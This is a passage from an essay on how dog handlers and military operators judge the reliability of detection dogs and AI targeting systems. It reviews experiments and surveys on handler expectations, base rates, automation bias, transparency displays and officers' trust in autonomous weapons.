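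Handlers' preparation varies more than the pass marks. *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American handlers of explosives dogs. Of those who answered, 92 percent said certification was compulsory and 90 percent trained for more than four hours a week, but 26 percent used no formal training guide.

Karpinsky and colleagues tested 56 working teams on the searches in Standard 092 and on some more realistic ones. None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day met the standard. The best team found 88 percent of the targets, with a false-alert rate of 6 percent, and 36 teams found half or fewer. Teams that did well on the standard searches also tended to do well on the realistic ones, so the test probably measures something useful.

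The low scores may reflect limited training and difficult conditions rather than the dogs' ability. Four of the six explosives are hard for trainers to obtain, and the days were long and often hot. At one site, teams found one explosive in taped parcels 5 percent of the time on the first day and 67 percent on the second. Many handlers there said they did not normally train with closed boxes. Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, told FIU News that she blamed a lack of support for handlers and did not think the standard was too high (*New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*).

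Some detection failures are hard for a handler to anticipate. In *An Evaluation of Detection Dog Generalization to a Large Quantity*, all seven dogs detected a familiar 30-gram training sample, but five missed 13 kilograms of an unfamiliar explosive in the same setting. Most of the dogs did alert to 30 grams of the unfamiliar explosive. A handler would expect the larger quantity to be easier to find, and her dog's excellent record with small samples would reinforce that mistaken expectation.

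### Handlers who expected a find

The best-known experiment on this subject is *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), by Lisa Lit (a former detection-dog handler), Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer. They recruited 18 certified teams from law-enforcement agencies. According to their university, UC Davis (2011), the teams searched four rooms in a church that none of them had visited before. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked where a scent was.

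There were no drugs or explosives in any room. The rooms differed as follows:

- one had neither paper nor a decoy;
- one had red paper;
- one had hidden decoys, sausage and tennis balls, to attract the dog;
- one had red paper at the site of a decoy.

Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes each time, and an observer noted where the handler said the dog had alerted. In 144 searches, the handlers reported 225 alerts, all false. Only 21 searches correctly ended with no alert. In the rooms with paper, the alerts clustered at the marked spots, and the paper influenced where handlers reported alerts more than the sausage and tennis balls did.

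The evidence that handlers' beliefs affected the alerts comes from the locations of the alerts and from the larger number of alert-free searches in rooms without paper. The total of 225 false alerts does not by itself show that belief caused them. The handlers had reason to expect scents in every room, so the experiment had no comparison room where they expected nothing, and the average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions.

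Nobody filmed the dogs, so it is unclear whether handlers prompted them to sit by slowing down or staring at the paper marker, or announced alerts when the dogs had only paused. Lit called for a repeat with video to look for hidden cues. Critics also objected to the deception. Organisers seldom tell handlers on patrol exactly where the drugs are, and it was reasonable for the handlers in the study to believe the organiser.

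The result also mattered legally, because in most American states a certified drug dog's alert entitles police to search a car, according to KUNR (2017). Trainers and handlers denounced the experiment, which Lit now calls "a real career-ender", according to WSIU, and she could not get their cooperation for further research.

A dog-sport blog, *Is your K9 nose work dog working you* (2014), summarises a contrasting study from Roger Abrantes's website. In that study, dogs found real targets whatever their handlers believed. False alerts rose when handlers believed a target was present, but the increase was not statistically significant. A blog's summary is weak evidence, and the finding about real targets does not contradict Lit's, because the rooms in her study contained no targets.

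### What an expected alert is worth

Whether the handler cues the dog or misreads it, her expectation helps to produce the signal that she then treats as independent evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that she thinks there is an even chance of a bomb in a suitcase. Her dog alerts to 90 percent of suitcases with bombs and 10 percent of those without. After an alert, the chance of a bomb is 90 percent:

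0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose that her suspicion raises the false-alert rate to 50 percent for suitcases like this one. The same alert now implies a chance of only about 64 percent:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64

If a dog alerted at every suitcase its handler suspected, its alerts would give her no more reason for suspicion than she already had. She would still feel 90 percent sure of an alert if she judged it by the dog's usual record.

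Long experience with a dog may not correct this error. A handler discovers a false alert only when somebody opens the suitcase, and she may never hear about a bomb she missed. Meanwhile, the dog's responses keep matching her hunches, which she could easily take as proof of its skill and her own.

### Signs that handlers missed

DeChant, Ford and Hall ran a milder test, without deception, in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020). They filmed 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams searching three areas. The first two areas held one target each, and the third held none. They told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and did not tell the others how many targets to expect.

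This information made no significant difference to false alerts in the empty area. Both groups later reported similar expectations of finding something there, so the information may not have changed what the handlers believed. Overall, 40 percent of the professional teams gave a false alert in that area. Of the eight sport handlers in the informed group who had already found both targets, two still called an alert there, although they should have known there was nothing to find.

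The misses are better evidence about the effect of familiarity. When a professional team missed a target, the dog had on average sniffed the target's hiding place for 9.5 seconds longer than a comparable spot nearby, but the handler called no alert. Wood reads this sort of informal sign in his own dog. More experienced handlers did not have fewer false alerts, although a modest benefit could easily go undetected in a sample of 20 professional teams.

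Even a handler who notices the sniffing cannot be sure what it means. DeChant and colleagues cite an experiment by Concha and colleagues in which dogs sniffed less before correctly rejecting a sample than before any other response, including false alerts. Long sniffing is therefore a reason to look again. Someone searching a room can usually do so, but the lieutenant may not have time once her munition starts to dive.

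An evaluator who knows the answer may also give it away. NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment* defines a test that prevents this because neither the assessor nor the handler knows whether there is a target or where it is. DeChant and colleagues found similar accuracy whether their judge watched the search or faced a wall, but the judge was a researcher who knew about accidental cues. Karpinsky and colleagues did not use double-blind tests and acknowledge that their evaluators may have given unintentional hints.

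### Changing the handler

Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, compared a familiar handler with an unfamiliar one. The familiar handler had trained nine dogs for three months to find tiger droppings. The unfamiliar handler read notes on each dog, met them on the first day of testing, and had about half an hour of practice. The dogs searched lines of 18 bricks, two of which held the target, and each dog examined 144 samples with each handler.

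The dogs found an average of 85 percent of the targets with the familiar handler and 48 percent with the newcomer. Three dogs found no targets with the newcomer, while three others found every target with both women. The dogs were more distracted with the newcomer, and the more distracted they were, the fewer targets they found.

These were not professional dogs, and with only two handlers the experiment cannot fully separate familiarity from other differences between the women. It also provides little evidence about whether a familiar handler *judges* a dog better, because an observer recorded the dogs' indications and told the handler whether each was right. The scores mostly reflect how well the dogs worked. Better work by the dogs may be reason enough to keep a team together. Jamieson and colleagues note that the Belgian military considers a dog team fully operational after two weeks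 with a new handler, and question whether that is long enough.

### When targets are rare

Most airport bags contain no explosives, and dogs notice when they rarely earn a reward in a place. In an experiment by Gazit and colleagues, dogs repeatedly searched one path with five targets and another with none. When the researchers later hid explosives on the second path, the dogs found far fewer of them.

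DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues tested 23 operational dogs with a target in only 10 percent of trials, and the dogs responded correctly 67 percent of the time (*Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, 2023). The researchers then trained some of the dogs with targets in 90 percent of trials, and gradually reduced the figure to 20 percent for the others. When targets again became rare or absent, the dogs trained with gradually fewer targets were 93 percent accurate, while those trained at 90 percent were 82 percent accurate.

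*Calibrating canines* recommends another remedy, planting a harmless scent where the dogs work so that they occasionally find something. Many handlers use neither remedy. In an earlier survey of professionals, 45 percent ran less than one search without a target per training session, and 13 percent never ran any.

A handler who learns her dog's reliability in training, where finds are common, will therefore tend to overestimate it on duty. Even if the dog never lost interest, she would tend to trust its alerts too much, because a larger share of alerts are false when explosives are rare. Suppose a team that only just meets Standard 092 checks 1,000 bags, ten of which contain explosives. It finds nine of the ten but may also give false alerts on almost 99 of the other 990 bags, so only about one alert in 12 is correct.

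### From dogs to machines

The same calculation about rare targets applies to the lieutenant's munition. If the valley has few tanks and many tractors, many of the munition's "tank" labels could be wrong even though it did well in tests with equal numbers of each. Unlike the network, the person watching it may also get bored.

The munition also cannot read her posture. If its software is fixed, it gives the same image the same label whatever she hopes to see. Her expectations can still affect the results through the controls, for example if she lowers the confidence threshold for marking a target because she is sure the tanks are there. They can also enter through retraining. If engineers train the next version on labels she confirmed, and she confirmed doubtful shapes more readily where she expected tanks, that version may repeat her mistakes, which would look like independent confirmation.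 She can also misread the display, which experiments on automation bias examine more directly.

The handler-change result transfers poorly to munitions, because familiarity with a handler does not improve a munition's own performance. Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025), in *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together*, observe that dog handlers in airport security often work only with particular dogs, while X-ray operators typically rotate between machines and rely on general expectations of the technology. If long familiarity with one system is worthwhile, the benefit has to come from better human judgment.

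Annual certification suits dogs because they usually change slowly. An army that certified the lieutenant and her munition as a pair would need to consider retesting them after each software update.

Because a network can be copied, researchers could also run a better experiment. They could record a network's labels for thousands of scenes, including many without tanks, and ask experienced handlers and newcomers which labels they would trust. Everyone would see the same labels, so if the experienced handlers did better, the difference would have to come from the people.

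## Laboratory experiments on when people rely on a machine

Such an experiment needs a standard for when someone should trust a label. The lieutenant is well calibrated if her estimate of the chance that a "tank" label is right matches the share of "tank" labels that are right in the same conditions.

A supervisor's probability estimates can be perfectly calibrated and still not help her identify targets. If she knows that 2 percent of the vehicles in a district are enemy tanks and gives every vehicle a 2 percent chance of being one, her estimates match the facts, but she cannot pick out a single tank. She also has to tell the system's correct labels from its incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, therefore judges reliance case by case, counting each acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance and each rejection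 of correct advice as under-reliance. This suits experimenters, who know the right answers, but it can be unfair to the people they test. If a system is right 99 times in 100, an operator who always follows it counts as over-relying the one time it is wrong, although following it was sensible.

### How sure an operator should be before she strikes

Whether a label is good enough to act on depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an air-defence operator is watching a track, which is an object that her radar is following, and the system marks it as hostile. Call the probability that it really is hostile *p*, the cost of striking something harmless *W*, and the cost of missing a real threat *M*. If she strikes, the average cost is (1 − p) × W. If she holds fire, it is p × M. Striking is the better choice only if

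p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a wrong strike would be nine times as bad as a missed threat, an operator should fire only when the probability of a threat is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. On a warship that may have a missile seconds away, a missed threat might be nine times as bad as a wrong strike, which gives a threshold of 0.1. If the probability of a threat is 0.5, the warship's operator should fire and the first operator should not, even if they use the same software.

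The rule leaves out the option of looking again, which is often better than either striking or giving up when an operator has time. It also doesn't set how bad each kind of error would be. Commanders should decide that before the mission, as part of prior control, because nobody can weigh the loss of an airliner against the loss of a destroyer in 12 seconds. The law of war also imposes duties, such as taking feasible steps to verify a target, that apply however the errors are weighted. But the rule gives armies and experimenters a definite number to compare with what an operator does.

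### Why a good classifier is often wrong about rare threats

Rare threats make hostile calls unreliable for the same reason that rare explosives make a dog's alerts unreliable. Suppose a classifier has 95 percent sensitivity, meaning that it marks 95 percent of hostile tracks as hostile. It also has 95 percent specificity, meaning that it clears 95 percent of harmless ones. If 2 percent of tracks are hostile, 10,000 tracks would divide like this:

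| | Marked hostile | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile tracks | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless tracks | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All tracks | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 hostile calls, about 28 percent, are right. An operator who hears that the classifier is "95 percent accurate" may think each hostile call is 95 percent likely to be right. With a threshold of 0.9, she would strike on every hostile call, and almost three out of four strikes would hit something harmless. The ship's operator, with a threshold of 0.1, should still fire.

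About 32 percent of the tracks would have to be hostile for hostile calls to be right 90 percent of the time. A second classifier might help. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, a track that both marked as hostile would be a real threat about 88 percent of the time, still just short of 90 percent. Two networks trained on similar pictures would probably share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

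A handler would have to make up this difference through familiarity. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has noticed the label flickers on doubtful tracks. She sets aside 480 flickering calls, five of which are real threats, and keeps 200 steady ones, 185 of which are real. The steady calls are right 92.5 percent of the time, so she can act on them. But to reach that rate, she has to discard 475 of the 490 false alarms while losing only five of the 190 real threats. A vague sense that something is "off" is unlikely to be that accurate.

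### What a clean record proves

Suppose the handler has watched her system complete 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. She can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same limit. She would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the limit to 0.1 percent, which would take almost six years at ten trials a week.

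The limit holds only for the same software under the same conditions. If only 30 of the 300 trials were in haze, the failure rate in haze could be almost 10 percent. If only 2 percent of the trials included a real threat, she has seen the system face about six, and it could still miss up to 39 percent of threats. She would probably feel that 300 successes in a row were much stronger evidence than this.

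A software update can do harm even if it makes the system more accurate, because people have to learn again when to trust it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people work with a simulated classifier and learn when to trust it. When the researchers replaced it with a more accurate version that made new mistakes, the teams could do worse than before. Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right.

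Suppose the old network is right about 900 of 1,000 vehicles, and all 100 of its mistakes happen in haze. The handler knows this and checks every label in haze herself, so the team makes no mistakes. The new version corrects 90 of the network's 100 errors but gets 60 vehicles wrong in clear weather. It makes 70 mistakes instead of 100. But the handler still checks only in haze, so the team's mistakes rise from none to 60. The new version is still right about 840 of the 900 vehicles the old one got right, which makes the update's compatibility 840 ÷ 900, or about 93 percent.

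Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates for three kinds of high-stakes prediction. Penalising new errors during training could improve compatibility, but it usually reduced accuracy somewhat. That trade-off might be reasonable for an army with handlers, but an army whose operators change systems every few weeks would gain less from it, because they would have few habits for an update to disrupt.

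### People who followed random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people defer to a machine whose track record they do not know. They asked volunteers to imagine directing an armed drone and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, to make clear the consequences of a mistake.

In each of 12 rounds, a volunteer saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each. Every photograph carried a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to recall, with no time limit, which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with her answer. She then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but the volunteers did not know that its opinions were random.

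| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal rates are shares of disagreements, not of people. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room persuaded the students no more than a projection of it did. When a plain machine disagreed through a text box, online participants changed their answers 65 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for an animated humanoid.

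The students would have done best to ignore the robot. Their first answers were right 72 percent of the time, so when the robot contradicted them at random, it was right only about 28 percent of the time. But they couldn't find this out, because nobody told them which answers were correct. They were also unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100. The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believes the robot is better should usually switch to its answer, so the volunteers' mistake was believing that it was.

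The experiment therefore measures trust in a machine people don't know, which a handler's training is supposed to replace with knowledge of the machine. It had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. The volunteers did use some judgment. Students who stuck to their answers had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than those who switched (49), and both groups were less willing to reverse a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one.

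Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation. That may help, but their own volunteers committed to an answer before the robot gave its answer, and most of the time they still deferred to the robot.

### Two and a half seconds to decide

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, gave people much less time. Seventeen participants in virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a drone as it flew over countryside in poor visibility. Whenever an object came into view, an AI assistant marked it red if it judged the object to be a target and blue if not. The participant had 2.5 seconds to press one of two buttons. The assistant was fast but less accurate in some blocks, and slower but more accurate in others.

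When the assistant was right, participants were right 87 percent of the time with the fast version and 90 percent with the slow one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50 percent with the fast version and 61 percent with the slow one. Baker and colleagues call the response to the fast assistant "blind compliance", but that term is too strong. Someone who blindly followed a wrong marker would never be right, and these participants were right about half the time. The two versions differed in both speed and accuracy, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the difference in results.

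Baker and colleagues then combined the participants' answers into simulated teams of eight, weighting the answers by response time. The teams reached 100 percent accuracy when the slow assistant gave wrong advice but only 74 percent when the fast one did, because its wrong markers tended to mislead the members on the same objects. The teams were only simulated, and 17 people is a small sample, but the result suggests that an army cannot count on extra supervisors to catch a machine's mistakes if they all look at the same display.

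*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also finds that people rely more on AI when they have less time. Its 28 participants made pathology assessments with and without time pressure, and an index of how far they followed the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure. This increase is modest, and it would be harmful only if the advice was worse than the participants' own judgment. People who were more confident before they had AI help tended to follow the advice less, but those who felt more confident while using the AI followed it more.

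Researchers experimenting with current AI tools tend to study different questions. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on outside help, and uses this effect to check a new measure of reliance. Forty people built web applications with any AI tools they liked, half in one hour and half in four, and a valid measure should give the hurried group higher scores. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a conversational assistant built on a language model with an ordinary graphical display for industrial tasks, but it measures how much people say they would rely on each in future. Neither study shows what an operator would do if given a language model's recommendation and a few seconds to consider it.

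Training may reduce the effect of bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) found that West Point cadets who had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft were less likely than civilians of similar age and education to change their answers after receiving advice.

### Displays that show plans, reasons and doubts

Engineers have long hoped to improve calibration by having the machine show more of its reasoning. In *Humans and Autonomy* (2017), Barnes, Chen and Hill reviewed a series of US Army tests based on a model with three levels of information: what the system is doing and plans to do, its reasons, and the outcome it predicts. Some displays also showed how uncertain the system was.

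In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, each participant supervised drones and other uncrewed vehicles in 24 simulated missions to defend a base. A planning program offered two plans and recommended the first. Information that arrived during the mission favoured the first plan in 63 percent of cases and the second in the rest. Participants who saw the program's reasons accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones than those who saw only its plans. They did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

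A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other information. Showing uncertainty improved people's choices, mostly by helping them reject bad recommendations, but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the program. In tests with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, however, uncertainty information brought no clear benefit. Barnes and colleagues concluded that the value of showing uncertainty depends on the task and the format, in ways nobody had yet worked out.

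More information can also do harm. In simulated convoy missions, short explanations of why a program recommended changing the route reduced over-reliance, but superfluous detail hurt performance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites studies that link elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance.

Some researchers measure only whether people comply. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants accepted a planner's new route for a drone twice as often when they could see the reason for the change. This is helpful if the new routes were better, but the same display would be dangerous if it also doubled acceptance of bad routes. A test therefore has to include bad routes.

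*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) tested people with both good and bad advice. In every eight trials, the AI recommended the best of four targets five times, a poorer one twice and the worst once. Some participants used an augmented-reality "X-ray" view that showed targets in their real positions behind obstacles, while others used a small flat map. The X-ray group's reliance errors were mostly over-reliance (following bad advice) rather than under-reliance (rejecting good advice). The map group made few errors of either kind, but they still followed bad advice about 0.72 times in eight trials, close to the 0.75 expected from choosing targets at random. The map helped them accept good advice much more than it helped them catch bad advice.

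These results transfer only partly to an opaque weapon. A route planner can truthfully show that one route uses less fuel, because it calculated the fuel, but a neural network has no such list of reasons to display. Predicted outcomes may be easier to show truthfully. Barnes and colleagues note that operators of the base-defence planner could not see how it worked but could still compare its plans by fuel use and time to the target. The lieutenant's munition could similarly display where it would strike, how soon, and how often such labels had been right in similar weather, without anyone having to explain the network.

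### Feeling in control

Operators' own reports may not show whether they control a system. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to measure meaningful human control in an experiment with a medical setting. Twenty-one volunteers without medical training played a doctor in a pandemic who had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The hospital had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients, who arrived faster than it could comfortably handle.

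Each volunteer first worked alone and then, in varying order, with three kinds of AI help:

- the AI gave information and advice, and the volunteer decided;
- the volunteer and the AI divided the patients between them;
- the AI decided about every patient, following values that the volunteer had stated beforehand.

The researchers measured control in three ways. They asked the volunteers how much control they had felt, and they compared each decision with ethical guidelines and with the volunteer's own stated moral values. The last measure failed because the stated values were unrelated to the decisions in every condition, including when the volunteers worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their direct questions about age, sex, marital status and profession did not make people think hard enough.

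Results on the other two measures differed. Compliance with the guidelines was highest when the volunteer and the AI divided the patients, and next highest when the AI only gave advice. When the AI decided everything, compliance was no better than when volunteers worked alone. Yet volunteers' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between conditions, so a commander who asked such operators whether they were in control would not have learned which arrangement worked better. Volunteers did report a lighter moral burden when the AI made all the decisions, which may be a warning sign in a job where someone has to answer for the result.

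The experiment is too limited to support van den Bosch and colleagues' suggestion that prior control contributes little to meaningful human control. The AI used a simple points formula with fixed cut-offs, so its poor score may show only that the formula was crude. A better formula, or a narrower task like the Harpy's search for a radar, might have produced a different result. A single ambulance nurse decided which choices complied with the guidelines, and he judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free. The volunteers said they had not felt much time pressure, so the experiment is a poor guide to decisions made in seconds.

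### Marines who thought they had trained a robot

The experiment that comes closest to testing the handler idea is *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis by a US Marine officer. Yurkovich asked whether infantry Marines would trust a ground robot more if they had trained its behaviour themselves. Forty Marines played a video game in which they steered a virtual copy of the robot through corridors, rooms and a courtyard. He told one group that they were teaching the robot how to behave, and their version of the game displayed a neural network that appeared to change after each exercise. He told the other group that the game would show them what the robot could do.

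Each Marine then sent the real robot to scout a courtyard and a building. While the robot scouted, he had to count red blocks on another screen, a task that stood in for a squad leader's other duties. Yurkovich recorded how well each Marine counted and how often he looked at the robot's video, on the theory that people check a machine less when they trust it. Afterwards the Marines filled in a questionnaire about trust.

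The training was staged. The game recorded nothing, and a hidden person drove the robot. For Marines who believed they had trained the robot, the driver watched them play and then copied some of their habits, such as how fast they crossed the courtyard and whether they stopped to inspect a box.

Yurkovich found no significant difference in trust between the Marines who thought they had trained the robot, who averaged 4.79 on a seven-point scale, and the others, who averaged 4.96. Both groups looked at the robot's video about 37 times. Twelve of the 19 supposed trainers asked to use the robot in autonomous mode instead of steering it, compared with nine of the 21 others, but chance could easily explain that gap. The supposed trainers spent longer on the game, about 19 minutes compared with 15, so they seem to have taken the task seriously.

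Forty people are too few to show that training has no effect. Yurkovich had planned for 50, but lost two days to snow and the Marines' training schedule. Even 50 would have given him only an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly large effect, about 0.7 of a standard deviation. His test result implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall in trust of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 0.3. The experiment is evidence against a large rise, but it leaves open a small rise, no change or a considerable fall. The interval for the choice of autonomous mode is also wide, from about 10 percentage points lower among the supposed trainers to about 50 points higher.

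The main problem is that Yurkovich measured how much the Marines trusted the robot, not whether they trusted it at the right times, and a larger sample would not have solved this. A good handler might trust her machine less than a newcomer does, because she has seen it fail. These Marines believed they had trained the robot, but they had never watched it learn or make mistakes in training, so they lacked the knowledge that real training might have given them.

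Two related experiments also suggest that familiarity does not automatically produce better results. Yurkovich describes one by Gutzwiller and Reeder, who had people help train software to plan searches. Participants chose plans from the human-trained software more often than plans from software that had learned alone, but trusted them less. However, they were judging plans from software that other people had trained, which is not a handler's situation. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured joint learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

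### From volunteers to combat

No participant in these experiments risked being killed or killing anyone. Yurkovich points out that his Marines lost nothing if the robot failed, and he recommends adding a competition or a penalty. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task was not particularly stressful and bore no resemblance to real military procedures for identifying threats. Fear might make a soldier rely more on a machine's answer, or ignore it and trust her own eyes, and experiments without fear cannot show which is more likely.

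Threats and errors also occur unrealistically often in the laboratory. Holbrook's robot disputed half of all answers, and 40 percent of the objects in Baker's task were targets. A volunteer who has just read an information sheet about imperfect AI is probably more alert than an operator whose system has made no serious mistake for weeks. But a soldier may have heard from other crews that the machine confuses tractors with tanks, while a volunteer knows nothing about its past.

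The short length of these experiments is a particular problem for testing the handler model. The Marines' 19 minutes with a game are a poor substitute for a year with one system, through updates, periods of poor performance and an enemy who keeps finding new ways to fool it. Researchers could study that kind of familiarity, but they would need a unit willing to keep the same people and machines together for long enough.

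Comparisons within an experiment probably transfer to combat better than the raw percentages do. If volunteers reject bad advice more often with one display than with another, an army has a reason to try that display with soldiers. But the 58 percent reversal rate among Holbrook's students is not an estimate of how often an experienced lieutenant would defer to her munition after three nights without sleep.

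## Surveys and field trials with soldiers and pilots

Researchers have asked officers, cadets and pilots which machines they would trust. Unlike most volunteers in laboratory experiments, these people may have to use robots in war. In a few field trials, researchers have also observed soldiers or pilots working alongside a machine.

### What American officers say they trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, now at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying at the Army's and Navy's war colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented products whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 usable ratings (Lushenko 2024, *Trust but verify*).

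Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved. The officers rated their trust in each technology from 1 to 5. Some of the results in the table are converted from Lushenko's 0-to-1 scale.

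| Change in the scenario | Average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale |
| --- | --- |
| From the fewest civilian deaths to the most | −1.2 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.4 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.4 |
| From control shared with a human to full autonomy | −0.4 |
| From strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.3 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.2 |

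Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, partly because the scenarios ranged from at most two deaths to a thousand or more. The officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia also had it. Full autonomy reduced trust most when the technology carried out strikes. But the officers trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control with a person, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible.

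Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a war. But the scenarios describe a battlefield technology, so the results probably apply better to the lieutenant's munition. The scenarios also included how many people the technology had killed and saved, which the lieutenant would not know until afterwards. The nine features did not include how well operators understood the system or how long they had worked with it, so the survey cannot show whether officers would prefer supervisors or handlers.

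One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. When threats are rare, a classifier that is more than 95 percent accurate can still be wrong most of the times it labels something hostile. Such a standard therefore needs to specify which measure, such as precision or accuracy, must be above 95 percent, and in what conditions.

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 university students training to become officers in the Army and other services. Junior officers are the people most likely to operate these technologies. The students trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly if they contributed a lot to the mission. The two groups differ in age, education and experience of war, and the survey cannot show which of these differences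 matters.

### Trust, approval and reliance

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the same two colleges. Officers read about a technology that helped with either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. They rated how much they trusted it and supported its use. A comparison group read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

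Officers trusted the technology least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, with trust about 19 percent lower than in the comparison group. For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, they supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suspects that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that they distrust. They might also want a weapon they doubt simply because the alternative is to send people.

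The finding shows why stated trust, an attitude, is a poor guide to reliance, which is behavior. The lieutenant might rate her trust in the munition at two out of five and launch it anyway because nothing else can reach the valley in time. Another might rate her trust at five but still check every label because her commander insists.

People may also rely on a technology in ways that questions about trust would not reveal. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) discuss "behavioral adaption", the tendency to take more risks with technology that seems safe. For example, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. A driver who did this could accurately describe how well her brakes worked and still be no safer for having them.

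Surveys of trust can still help an army predict which systems its soldiers will resist or leave unused. But to learn whether soldiers will catch a system's mistakes, someone has to observe them using it when it makes mistakes.

### Australian cadets and armed robots

In early 2019 more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered questions about going into combat in a team with robots. Almost all were between 18 and 24. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked how willing they would be to work with robots at four levels of independence:

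- When a human controlled every function, only 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.
- When the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself, 6 percent were.
- When it could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in predefined areas, 51.7 percent were still willing or somewhat willing.
- When it could decide by itself to use lethal force, 41.9 percent of the navy trainees, 48.2 percent of the army's and 50 percent of the air force's were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.

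In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, about 47 percent of trainees would refuse to deploy with fully autonomous weapons, when the three services are weighted by size. No service had a majority against. Many of the others were unsure, and 13.2 percent of all the trainees were fully willing. These figures do not support Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion that "a significant majority" would refuse, which iHLS's *Enhancing Trust in Manned-Unmanned Teams*, a trade-press summary, repeats.

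The answers also depended on how the question described the machine. Fifty-one trainees were unwilling or unsure about a robot under full human control, although the Australian forces already used remotely operated gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these trainees would refuse to serve in a unit with such a turret, so the word "robot" may have put some of them off.

The trainees cared most about whether a system worked properly. Over 86 percent rated targeting accuracy as an important risk, and 83 percent said the same of safety. Loss of human control was important to 75.5 percent, but accountability to only 59.4 percent. This ordering fits poorly with the handler model, which makes one soldier responsible for what the machine does. The trainees may have taken their accountability for granted, as Galliott and Wyatt suggest, or they may not yet have commanded anyone and so had little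 reason to think about it.

### Why a little experience may be worse than none

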